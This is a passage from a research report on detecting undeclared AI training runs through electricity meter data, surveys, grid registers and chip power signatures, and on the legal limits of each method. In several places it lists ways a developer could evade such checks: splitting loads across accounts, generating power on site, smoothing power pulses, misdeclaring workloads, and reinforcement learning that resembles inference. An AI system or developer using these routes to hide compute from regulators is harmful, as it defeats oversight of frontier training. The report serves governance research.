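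The residents also claimed that the searches violated the California constitution, but they lost that claim. The city and SMUD relied on *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 decision in which a California appeal court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity delivered to their homes, because the total doesn't show whether the power was used for growing cannabis, growing orchids or making pottery. The city said that it received only monthly totals and the result of the pattern check.

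EFF objects that SMUD searched the hourly readings for the police and passed on what it learned. This seems right, because the purpose of the pattern check was to separate cannabis lights from other heavy uses. The reasoning in *Stanley* therefore fits the first step of the search much better than the second. SMUD also argued that hourly readings reveal nothing intimate, and accused the residents' expert of changing his view after talking to their lawyers. But SMUD's own staff were using those readings to infer what was happening inside people's houses.

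SMUD also argued that customers had a choice, because they agree to its privacy policy, which allows disclosure to the police, and anyone who objected to a smart meter could have an analogue one for $145 plus $14 a month. Only about 700 customers have an analogue meter. It would hide a household's daily pattern of electricity use, but SMUD would still know the total. Customers also can't easily reject the privacy policy because, as Nguyen points out, they have no other electricity supplier.

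### From a house to a data centre

California's confidentiality law protects a "customer", who need not be a household. In 2015 and 2016, Sacramento police asked SMUD for data on warehouses as well as houses. A similar police search for data centres at another publicly owned utility in the state would therefore probably face the same objection. Santa Clara's city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, supplies dozens of data centres. But a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and other states have their own rules.

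A search for AI training can exclude households much more easily. The 4.2 MW training run at the EU threshold would use about 3 million kWh a month, over a thousand times Sacramento's final threshold. A regulator could set a threshold far above any home's use and still find a run of that size, unless the developer had split it among many small accounts.

American constitutional law also protects homes more strongly than businesses. The leading decision on smart meters is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. Naperville, a city in Illinois, owned the local utility and recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment because the readings could reveal what people did at home. But it found the search reasonable because the utility collected the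 data to run the grid rather than to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the utility took readings more often or gave the police easier access to the data.

Both sides in Sacramento could use this decision. It supports the residents' view that detailed readings are private, while the city and SMUD stressed that the court had allowed the collection. The decision is not much help to a data centre, because its reasoning is about the home. Fifteen-minute readings might show when a company's chips were busy, but they would not reveal details of home life, such as when someone goes to bed.

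Investigators can also get the records of a named customer with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), the federal Ninth Circuit upheld a subpoena from the Drug Enforcement Administration for the records of three homes in Alaska. The records only had to be relevant to an investigation the agency had the authority to conduct, so it did not need probable cause.

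This authority can extend further when the target is a company. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order. The Court said that agencies may check whether a company is complying with the law, even if they act only out of official curiosity. The demand must still be reasonably specific and relevant to something the agency may investigate. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of the Sacramento ruling, in which the lack of prior suspicion was decisive.

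The bigger obstacle in the United States is probably that no federal law requires developers to declare training runs. Without such a law, an agency can't easily claim that a utility's records are relevant to enforcement.

### Company secrets and European law

A data centre's main objection would be commercial, since competitors could learn from detailed readings how much computing a developer has and when it starts a large job. A company might call this a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret status usually restricts what officials may do with the data more than whether they may obtain it. American federal officials, for example, can face criminal charges for disclosing a company's confidential information without legal authority.

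EU law is similar. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, so it covers a household's meter readings but generally not a company's. Businesses still have some protection against intrusive searches. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated companies' rights when inspectors seized documents from their offices without a judge's permission. Asking a utility for a company's bills is much less intrusive.

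The EU's 2019 electricity directive requires network companies to keep commercially sensitive information confidential unless the law obliges them to disclose it. The 2016 directive on trade secrets likewise leaves in place laws that require companies to give secrets to public authorities. The AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to protect any secrets they receive. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to store meter data securely and limit who sees it, but it would not be grounds for refusing a clear statutory demand.

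European law may allow a bulk demand for data about individuals. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR did not rule out a request by Latvia's tax authority for information about everyone who had advertised a car on a certain website. The data had to be necessary for a specific purpose and cover no longer a period than that purpose required. A demand limited to companies with multi-megawatt accounts should be easier to justify, but a law would still have to authorise it.

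### Who does the looking

A utility has the strongest legal position when it analyses its own data to run its business. SMUD's Revenue Protection Unit uses software to look for signs of power theft in hourly readings, and the court's order does not restrict that work. The Naperville judges also accepted that a utility needs detailed data to manage its grid. The problem in Sacramento was that the same unit also answered police requests. On some lists from 2016, its analysts had crossed out many addresses and labelled the rest "growing". The court wrote that SMUD and the police had "developed a relationship beyond that of utility provider and law enforcement".

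A utility has no comparable business reason to look for undeclared training unless it requires customers to get approval for dense computing loads, as Chelan County did. In California, such a rule could also let a publicly owned utility share what it found, because the public-records law allows it to disclose data about a customer who has broken its usage policies.

Police or officials who ask a utility for customer data informally have the weakest case. The utility may breach a duty of confidentiality by agreeing, and they have no power to compel it. Sacramento's arrangement lasted about a decade partly because SMUD did not question whether there was an investigation. Given the judgment, a utility would be wise to ask whether there is one before it shares data.

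A regulator with a statutory power to demand account data would avoid both problems. The law could set the size of account, the period and the permitted use, and could allow demands without prior suspicion. The AI Act does not create such a power. It lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the company that provides a model, but its article on such requests does not mention electricity suppliers. The Commission could ask a known developer for its meter readings, but if it did not know who was training the model, it would have to find a national authority with the power to ask the utility.

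## What official statistics and registers show about data centres

Data on individual electricity accounts is difficult to obtain, but governments publish electricity statistics, and some now require data centres to report on themselves. If those reports covered every large site and the work it did, a regulator would have little need to look for undeclared training runs in meter data. No country seems to have reports that complete. The United States is still trying to establish how much electricity its data centres use in total.

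### The American pilot surveys

In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies of energy use at data centres. It had identified 196 companies running data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned web questionnaires for the two states and in-person interviews for the Virginia area. Participation was voluntary, and each company had to report on only one site. The companies reportedly ran 1,066 data centres in these places, so even if every company replied, the studies could have covered as few as 18% of the sites.

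EIA needed the surveys because its regular statistics do not separate data centres from other customers. Even its long-term projections put standalone data centres under "other buildings", and EIA can only estimate servers' share of commercial electricity use, at about 7% in 2025. Forecasts are even less precise. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a report arguing for more transparency, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028.

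Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked EIA for a compulsory annual survey. In their letter, published by Warren's office, they argue that the lack of reliable data makes it harder to plan the grid. They also ask for a comparison of AI servers with general cloud computing, the closest anyone in this debate came to asking what the computers are used for.

According to the reply from EIA's head, Tristan Abbey (EIA, 2026), the pilots' questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, and each data centre's type, age, floor area, cooling, servers and power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. To save companies effort, EIA gave each location only some of the questions.

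An investigator could use several of these answers. PUE, for example, would remove much of the uncertainty about cooling when predicting a site's electricity use from its chips. But a single annual total is even less informative than twelve monthly bills. Account A, the invented data centre that jumped from 30 MW to 70 MW for a three-month training run, would report about 350,000 MWh for the year, practically the same as a site that drew a steady 40 MW.

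EIA does not seem to have published the pilots' results. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) could find none by late November. Abbey had told the senators that the answers would not be official statistics and would mainly serve to improve the questions.

As part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, EIA approached 50 data centres and received only nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that proper statistics would require the industry's cooperation and a high-quality frame, the list of sites a survey starts from. A hidden facility would be missing from that list or listed as something else, so a survey of known data centres would miss it.

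After the first pilots, EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. On 27 November it proposed a national annual survey, Form EIA-872, covering every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. That number seems low, given that the pilot areas alone have 1,066 sites, although many of those may be under 1 MW.

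Abbey had promised the senators a mandatory survey, but it is unclear from the notice whether companies must respond. EIA has reason to be careful, because mining companies sued over the 2024 survey it launched under emergency powers. They called that survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. This time EIA is following the ordinary procedure and accepting public comments until 26 January 2027.

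Even a compulsory survey would be of little direct use to an AI regulator, because EIA would collect the answers under a confidentiality law. That law lets EIA publish only aggregates and, unless a company consents, use its identifiable answers only for statistics. An official looking for an undeclared run could therefore see the national total but not the suspected site's form.

### One site in a published total

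The main public source on who buys American electricity is another EIA form, the 861. Every utility reports its annual sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers, and EIA publishes each utility's figures the following autumn. EIA also publishes monthly sales by state and sector, based on a sample of utilities. Outsiders therefore have to wait for the annual release to get figures for every utility.

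American commercial customers buy roughly 120 million MWh of electricity a month. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would add about 30,000 MWh to each month's total, or 0.025%, which is too little to detect in a national figure. For a utility that sells a million MWh a month to businesses, the same run would add 3%, and a run at the EU's 10^25 threshold would add 0.3%. Hot weather could easily change that utility's total by more.

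The larger run would, however, quadruple the commercial sales of a small utility, such as a rural co-operative that normally sells 10,000 MWh a month to businesses. The annual figures would show the jump only after the run had finished, and a local newspaper would probably have reported on the building before they were published.

These statistics will soon be more specific. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will require utilities to report electricity sold to data centres separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). President Trump signed the act on 3 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*). EIA will have to change Form 861 to include computing loads.

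If a utility has only one data centre, the new figure would be that customer's annual consumption, and EIA will have to decide whether to publish it. The utility would also have to know which of its customers are data centres, so a cluster in a building labelled as a warehouse would probably stay in the general commercial total.

EIA could at least use the new form to check the new survey. If a state's utilities reported selling an average of 500 MW to data centres there, and the sites' own answers added up to 430 MW, EIA would know that its list of sites was missing something. It could fix the list, but confidentiality would stop it from telling an AI regulator which site it had found.

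### The 15/15 rule

Researchers and city planners often want electricity figures for areas smaller than a utility's whole territory, such as a postal district. To protect customers' privacy, regulators in several states, including Colorado and Illinois, have adopted the 15/15 rule. A utility may release a group's total electricity use only if the group has at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of the total.

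Suppose that a district has 40 businesses drawing 1 MW each, and then a data centre opens.

| Customers in the group | Total | Largest customer's share | Can the utility release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 businesses | 40 MW | 2.5% | Yes |
| 40 businesses and a 4.2 MW data centre | 44.2 MW | 9.5% | Yes |
| 40 businesses and a 60 MW data centre | 100 MW | 60% | No |
| 340 businesses and a 60 MW data centre | 400 MW | 15% | Yes |

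The 60 MW data centre makes up 60% of its 100 MW group, so the utility has to withhold the figure. It can release a total only after adding enough neighbouring districts to bring the group up to 400 MW. In general, the group must be at least

customer's load ÷ 0.15

or nearly seven times the size of its largest member. The rule therefore removes exactly the accounts that a search for AI training would want to examine, or combines them with so many others that they hardly affect the total. If the 60 MW site shut down completely, the 400 MW figure would fall by 15%, and no single customer can ever move a released total by more than that.

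The utility could instead leave out the data centre and release the other 40 MW. But if the group's total were published elsewhere, anybody could subtract the 40 MW from it and get the data centre's 60 MW. Statisticians prevent this by withholding a second figure. For example, if a county of five districts publishes its total, it must withhold the figures for at least two districts to hide either one. One large data centre can therefore lead statisticians to withhold its neighbours' figures along with its own.

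A missing figure is a small clue. In the district above, the total would disappear once the data centre passed about 7.1 MW, and an outsider who had been collecting the figures would see when that happened. The total could also disappear because a hospital had expanded, or because a few shops had closed and left fewer than 15 customers. While the total was missing, the outsider couldn't tell from the figures whether the site had stayed at 8 MW or grown to 800 MW.

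The rule limits only what a utility releases, so the utility can still run any detector on its own unaggregated records. An authority with the legal power to demand account records would not depend on released totals either, though Sacramento's police turned out to lack that power for whole postal areas. The rule is mainly an obstacle for academics, journalists and foreign officials. For instance, if the European Commission suspected a run in Colorado and had no agreement with the American authorities, it would have to rely on released totals.

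### Site-by-site reporting in Europe

The European Union already collects the data that EIA proposes to collect. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year. That threshold is low enough to include almost any building that could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

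Under a 2024 regulation, operators report each site's name, owner and location, its floor area, its installed computing power, and the energy used by the whole site and by the computing equipment alone. They also report water use, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, data traffic, and whether the site serves its owner or rents space to others. They don't have to report how many AI chips the site has or whether anyone trains models there.

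Some of these figures could still help an investigator. An average draw close to the installed power would suggest that the equipment is busy nearly all the time. Heavy computing with very little data traffic might suggest training, since a service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with them. This sign is weak, because text answers use little bandwidth and many scientific computing centres would look similar.

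Almost none of this is public for individual sites. The directive requires operators to publish information about their data centres, except for business secrets. The Commission's database shows only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and the 2024 regulation requires officials to keep the individual reports confidential. The Commission holds site-level energy data and also enforces the AI Act, but it isn't obvious that its AI Office may use reports that another department collected for energy policy.

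Compliance has also been poor. According to the Commission's first technical assessment of the scheme, in 2025, only about a third of the expected data centres reported in the first round. National governments decide how to penalise data centres that don't report, and several were late in setting up the system. A developer hiding a training run could have failed to report without standing out, because most data centres didn't report either.

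### Registers of large connections

Grid operators need to know about large data centres more urgently than statisticians do. If a 500 MW site suddenly disconnects, the operator has to deal with the surplus power within seconds. Other customers may also have to pay for unused lines if a developer asks to connect a site and never builds it.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers new grid connections of 75 MW or more. A developer has to tell the utility whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state, provide information about its backup generators, and show that it has the land and the money. The grid operator must be able to cut the site's power in an emergency. The law gives Texas a good picture of who wants a large connection and where, but doesn't require customers to say what their computers will run.

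In July 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards, to produce mandatory standards for computing loads, according to Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. NERC filed a proposal in November. It would apply to data centres of at least 50 MW on high-voltage connections, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). According to the same report, FERC has approved a register to which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more, as part of the rules for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States.

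Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the Department of Energy told FERC that even closer tracking would help, with continuous updates on whether each project enters service, shrinks or falls behind schedule. An investigator could then compare the growth of a site like account C with an up-to-date schedule.

Thresholds are the main weakness of these registers:

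| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Would it include a 4.2 MW site? |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 0.5 MW of computing equipment | Yes |
| EIA's proposed survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | Yes |
| PJM's register | 50 MW | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | No |

A 49 MW site with H100s would fall just below the 50 MW threshold for PJM's register. At 40% utilisation, it could pass the EU's compute threshold in about eight days and reach 10^26 FLOP in 77 days. The 50 MW threshold makes sense for protecting the grid, because a small site can't destabilise it. A register for AI would need a much lower threshold, perhaps closer to the 500 kW in a state bill that Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* reproduces. The bill would also require data-centre owners to report monthly to the state's energy commission.

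### Asking every large customer

These schemes suggest a simpler approach than anomaly detection. An authority could ask utilities for a list of every customer above, say, 3 MW and write to each one asking what it runs. Utilities know who these customers are because anyone who wants to connect several megawatts to the grid has to apply, and the utility studies whether its lines can cope before the two sign a contract, often after months of negotiation.

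The strongest argument against building a detector is that an authority could instead write to every customer that draws enough power for a run above the threshold. In the earlier example of a utility with 10,000 business accounts, only 200 drew that much, which is few enough for a small office to handle. The authority could write to all 200 without knowing what a normal data centre looks like. EIA estimates that its proposed survey would take companies 12,200 hours a year in total, at a cost of about $1.2 million, which is less than the price of fifty H100s.

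A letter would also reach account B, which draws 70 MW all year and passes every statistical test on its monthly bills. The authority could send one as soon as a customer applied for a connection, whereas a bill arrives after the customer has used the electricity.

ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, planned to survey more than 400 data centres as part of an audit for the governor, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026).

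If three of the 200 customers were training undeclared models, they would probably lie about it, and the authority would receive 200 innocent-sounding letters. The false letters would still be useful, because they would give the authority claims to test, and lying could itself be an offence. If B's operator admitted to only 40,000 H100s, for example, its bills would show 18 MW more than a site with that many chips should use. To match the bills, it would have to declare roughly the right number of chips, about 54,000.

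The operator could still say that all 54,000 were running inference, and the authority could not disprove this from the bills. It would need evidence from inside the site, such as records of the work or an inspection. With an accurate list of hardware, inspectors would at least know where to go, which is a large part of the job.

The utility's named customer may not know what the computers are being used for. In a data centre that rents space to thirty firms, the landlord can say who the tenants are and how much power each has reserved. But one tenant may be a cloud company that rents its chips by the hour to hundreds of others. The authority would have to question the landlord, then the cloud company, then the cloud company's customers, and an undeclared run might belong to a customer unknown to the utility.

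A list of data centres also leaves out buildings that nobody has described as data centres. Listing all large electricity customers partly solves this, because a factory with a hidden cluster would then get a letter too. However, its owner could answer truthfully about the factory and leave out the cluster. A developer could also stay below the threshold by splitting the work across several smaller accounts, or by generating electricity on site so that the utility records less consumption. A detector would still be useful in these cases, for example to find a supposed plastics factory whose consumption never falls at night.

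*Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of companies answered a state agency's survey. If only a third of the 1,400 filers EIA expects replied, more than 900 would not, and an authority could infer almost nothing about any of them from the lack of a reply. If the law imposed serious fines and 98% replied, only 28 would remain. An authority could visit all 28, and refusing to answer would be a better reason for suspicion than most statistical flags.

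An honest answer about how a site is used can also go out of date while its grid connection stays the same. A site that ran inference in January can start training on the same chips in February. An annual survey would miss this, and so would a register that collects information only when a customer connects. The authority could require operators to report each change of use, but a developer who had already ignored the AI Act's duty to notify might well ignore that requirement too.

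## How fine a power reading must be to tell training from other computing

Training and inference can produce the same monthly electricity bill, but their power use changes differently from second to second. Whether the difference is visible in meter data depends on how often the meter takes a reading and how many machines it covers.

### Why power rises and falls during training

A large training run divides its data among thousands of chips. Each chip runs its portion through the model, then works backwards to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and update the model, and none can continue until all have finished. Each round is called an iteration, and a run has many thousands of them.

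During training, chips use far more power while calculating than while exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip can go from nearly its full rated power to nearly idle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI servers, reports that an H100's power use falls by 80% within milliseconds. If this happened at once to all 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, the site's load would drop by about 9 MW.

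According to Choukse and colleagues, the time between these drops ranges from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the large job they recorded, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), which means each cycle took between a third of a second and five seconds. They say a single data centre's load can swing by tens of megawatts.

Training also causes slower dips in power. The job regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so it can resume after a fault. During a checkpoint, power falls steeply and recovers tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A faulty chip can stop the whole job until the software restores the last checkpoint.

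Inference has a different power pattern from training because the chips don't all have to wait for one another. A chip draws a short burst of high power to process a prompt, then less power to generate the answer. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power readings from AI chips, these swings continue under steady demand, without the regular drops that checkpoints cause in fine-tuning.

Chips work in step during training, so their power swings add up across a site, while the swings from inference mostly cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the combined swing of N chips grows in proportion to N if they work in step, but only to √N if they don't. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 W, the site's load moves by 3 MW when they work in step, but typically by only 30 kW when they don't.

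*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Dominion, which supplies power to much of Virginia, found such a cycle, at 0.40 Hz, in a year of grid records and at first mistook it for a stability problem. The records came from synchrophasors, instruments that measure the grid many times a second. Dominion was not looking for undeclared training, but the case suggests that a utility may already have suitable readings for some large sites, separate from its billing data.

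### What readings from a single chip can show

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether readings from a single chip are enough to recognise training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, recorded one chip's power during several kinds of work. The researchers fitted a verifier only to recordings of Llama models in training, then measured how far other recordings deviated from the fitted pattern.

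The verifier placed training of Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, close to the Llama pattern although it had no examples of Qwen. Inference and training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were further away. Training of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. The Qwen result suggests that the pattern is not specific to one company's models. But the verifier placed ResNet-50 far from the pattern even though it was being trained, so a regulator using this verifier might miss a large model whose training doesn't resemble Llama's.

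Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a much wider range of examples. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to these measurements.

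The forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. When the researchers fitted it to eight of the nine chip models, it scored above 99% on the one they left out, whichever that was. The forest used eight measurements besides power, so the result does not show that one power reading a second is enough alone. The measurements also pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on them.

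The false-positive rate was 3.06%. At that rate, a site using 10,000 chips only to serve users would have about 300 wrongly flagged at each check. However, a training run at the EU's compute threshold needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, so an authority could ignore scattered flags and look for thousands of chips flagged together. This would work less well if false flags also came in groups, which seems likely where thousands of chips run the same software.

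In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU, so they did not have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

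The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters. The speed of this step depends more on the chip's memory than on its calculating power, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256, or about 39,000 a second, made little difference. The probe detects changes in current but not its steady level, whereas a monthly bill shows total consumption but not these brief changes.

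In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on an H200, but fitted the detector only to the work the operator had declared, so that it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of training Kimpson had placed among inference work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate was measured mostly on an idle chip, which ran inference for only 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The detector raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but so short a test can't rule out six an hour. The detector also needs recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, it flagged idleness 99.97% of the time. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Busy non-AI programs set off the detector almost continuously, so a regulator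 would still have to ask the operator what the chip was doing.

Accuracy generally falls when the operator adapts its work to avoid detection. The two probe studies used only one chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has more than 2,000 times as many.

### From the chip to the building's meter

Some of the detail that reveals training on a single chip never reaches the building's meter, so a faster meter there can't recover it. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply responds more slowly. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* puts the fastest change in a whole facility's load at about 50 milliseconds.

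The cycle of calculation and communication is visible in meter readings, and it is much clearer for a building than for one chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, each iteration changed the chip's 370 W draw by only a few watts, because it had no other chips to wait for.

To test detection at the level of a whole site, they had to simulate the power, because they had no measurements from a real one. The simulated training runs had between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, and power fell by about 30% in the quiet part of each cycle. The detector works in three steps:

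1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. Calculate how much of the variation in each piece occurs at each frequency.
3. Look for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece, allowing it to drift slowly.

The third step has to allow for drift because an overheating chip or a busy network can slow the whole run. In simulated inference, the variation spread over many frequencies and none stood out for long. The detector found at least 96% of the training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In most tests, the main run used 90% of the computing power, but the detector still worked when its share was 20%.

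A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to about one false alarm in 700 site-days by combining each day's recordings.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training half came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of grid stability that based its figures on published research. The researchers created the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real readings. The simulation's 30% fall in power is cautious compared with the 80% that *EasyRider* gives for an H100, so real training might be easier to see. But real cycles can be slower than any in the simulation. Dominion's rhythm was just within the detector's frequency range, but the slowest part of the variation that Choukse and colleagues recorded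 was outside it.

A regular rhythm can also have a cause other than training. Servers that process prompts in bulk (bulk inference) may repeat the same steps together, and an A100's power controller can produce a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. The controller cycles of separate chips should mostly cancel out across a large site, but the rhythm from bulk inference might not.

A power reading without regular pulses does not rule out training. Large power swings can damage the grid, so data center operators have started to smooth them, sometimes with batteries. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software on a large training cluster removed the pulses completely.

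### What averaging removes

Suppose a data centre's power draw alternates between 100 MW and 60 MW every second. A meter taking ten readings a second would show the cycle clearly. A meter that reports the average for each second might show 100, 60, 100, 60, but if its one-second periods started half a second later, each would cover half a second at 100 MW and half a second at 60 MW, and every reading would be 80 MW.

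Longer averages remove the cycle. A 15-minute reading covers 450 full cycles and averages 80 MW. Starting and ending partway through a cycle would change it by only about 0.02 MW, far less than the error of an ordinary meter. The monthly bill would contain a single figure, 57,600 MWh, the same as for a site serving users at a steady 80 MW.

For a smooth cycle, the fraction of the swing that remains after averaging is

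|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

where f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. With one cycle a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second leaves none. With one cycle every five seconds, a one-second average still leaves 94%, but a 15-minute average leaves less than 0.2%.

Kimpson and colleagues recommend a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. When they took only one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect. These limits apply to runs that cycle about once a second, so a meter that reports every second might be enough for a run with slower iterations.

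Smart meters, which Parshall puts at about 85% of American commercial meters, are much too slow for any of this, but they can still show slower events. If the 80 MW site drops to 20 MW for a 30-second checkpoint, its 15-minute reading falls by 2 MW and its hourly reading by 0.5 MW. If a fault stops the job for 20 minutes and the site again drops to 20 MW, the hourly reading falls from 80 MW to 60 MW. The monthly total falls by 20 MWh, or 0.03%.

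A chip failure could be the most useful clue in 15-minute data. When a site is serving users, a broken chip should affect only the few chips working with it, but in training it can stop the entire job. Repeated sudden drops in power across most of a site would suggest that its chips work together, though a cooling or network failure could have the same effect.

Computer Weekly examined half-hourly readings from the network company UK Power Networks for 96 data-centre sites in and around London. It attributed some of the increases in power use to training runs and others to the arrival and testing of new chips. Both explanations are plausible, but half-hourly readings can't distinguish a training run from new customers whose work needs the same amount of power.

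Combining several buildings on one meter makes the readings still harder to interpret. Suppose a campus has ten buildings like the one in the example, each swinging 20 MW above and below its average of 80 MW. If all ten work on one job in step, the campus swings 200 MW either way, or 25% of its average load. If each runs its own job, the typical swing is about 63 MW, or 8%. Fast readings might still show each job at its own frequency, but slower readings would mix them together. Training campuses now range from 300 MW to 10,000 MW, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

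The table shows what an investigator could expect to see if nothing smooths the load.

| One reading every | One chip | A building running one job | A campus running several jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Busy and idle periods; often enough to recognise training if the chip's other measurements are available | Cycles of several seconds, checkpoints and faults | The same events, but smaller compared with the total |
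| 15 minutes | How busy the chip was | The start and end of a large run, long faults and perhaps checkpoints | The start and end of a run that uses much of the campus |
| Hour | How busy the chip was | The start and end of a large run, and faults lasting many minutes | Only the largest changes |
| Month | Total energy | Total energy, with a change if a large run starts or ends | Total energy for all jobs |

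### Training that looks like serving users

The detectors described so far rely on training and inference being separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. In this form of post-training, a model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, the same work the model does when serving users.

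Generating text also takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 60 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Generation took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the answers included long reasoning. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives a higher range of 70–80% for typical jobs.

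Generating answers can take an even larger share of a reinforcement learning run's electricity than of its chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports power readings for Olmo 3, an openly released family of language models. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated answers drew about 600 W each, while those that updated the model drew only 130–220 W because they often waited for new text. If four chips in five were generating answers, they would use about 93% of the power, and most of the site would look like an inference service.

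This work can add a lot to a model's total. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B used 17 times as much energy as post-training the instruction-following version, mostly because of text generation. Generating private training data counts towards the EU's threshold, so a detector could correctly identify work as inference even though it legally counts as training.

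Reinforcement learning may have a slower power cycle, rising and falling once per step, if all the chips generate text and then all update the model. Many chips also sit idle while the last few finish the longest answers. If a step lasts ten minutes, readings every minute might show the cycle. But if some chips generate text while others update the model, as with Olmo 3, the site's total power could be much steadier.

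A developer might also train a model continuously, updating it with new data while people are using it. The run would then have no clear beginning, and the site's load would never jump. Because the EU threshold is cumulative, the authority would have to add up the training over many months, but a detector that recognises training does not measure how much of it took place.

Kimpson and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with sites that are legally allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones. Their detector would flag that work too, but its output would not show whether the work exceeded the permitted size. The size of the power swing is only a rough guide to the size of the training run. In the example that alternates between 60 and 100 MW, the 40 MW swing could come from half the site's peak load falling by 80% or from the whole site's load falling by 40%.

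## Loads the utility meter does not show

All the detectors so far rely on the utility meter recording most of a site's electricity use, but at some of the largest AI sites it records only a small part. Other ordinary business practices, such as a landlord changing tenants, leave the total on the meter but make it a poor guide to the computing being done. A company can do all of this without meaning to hide anything.

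### Gas turbines in Memphis

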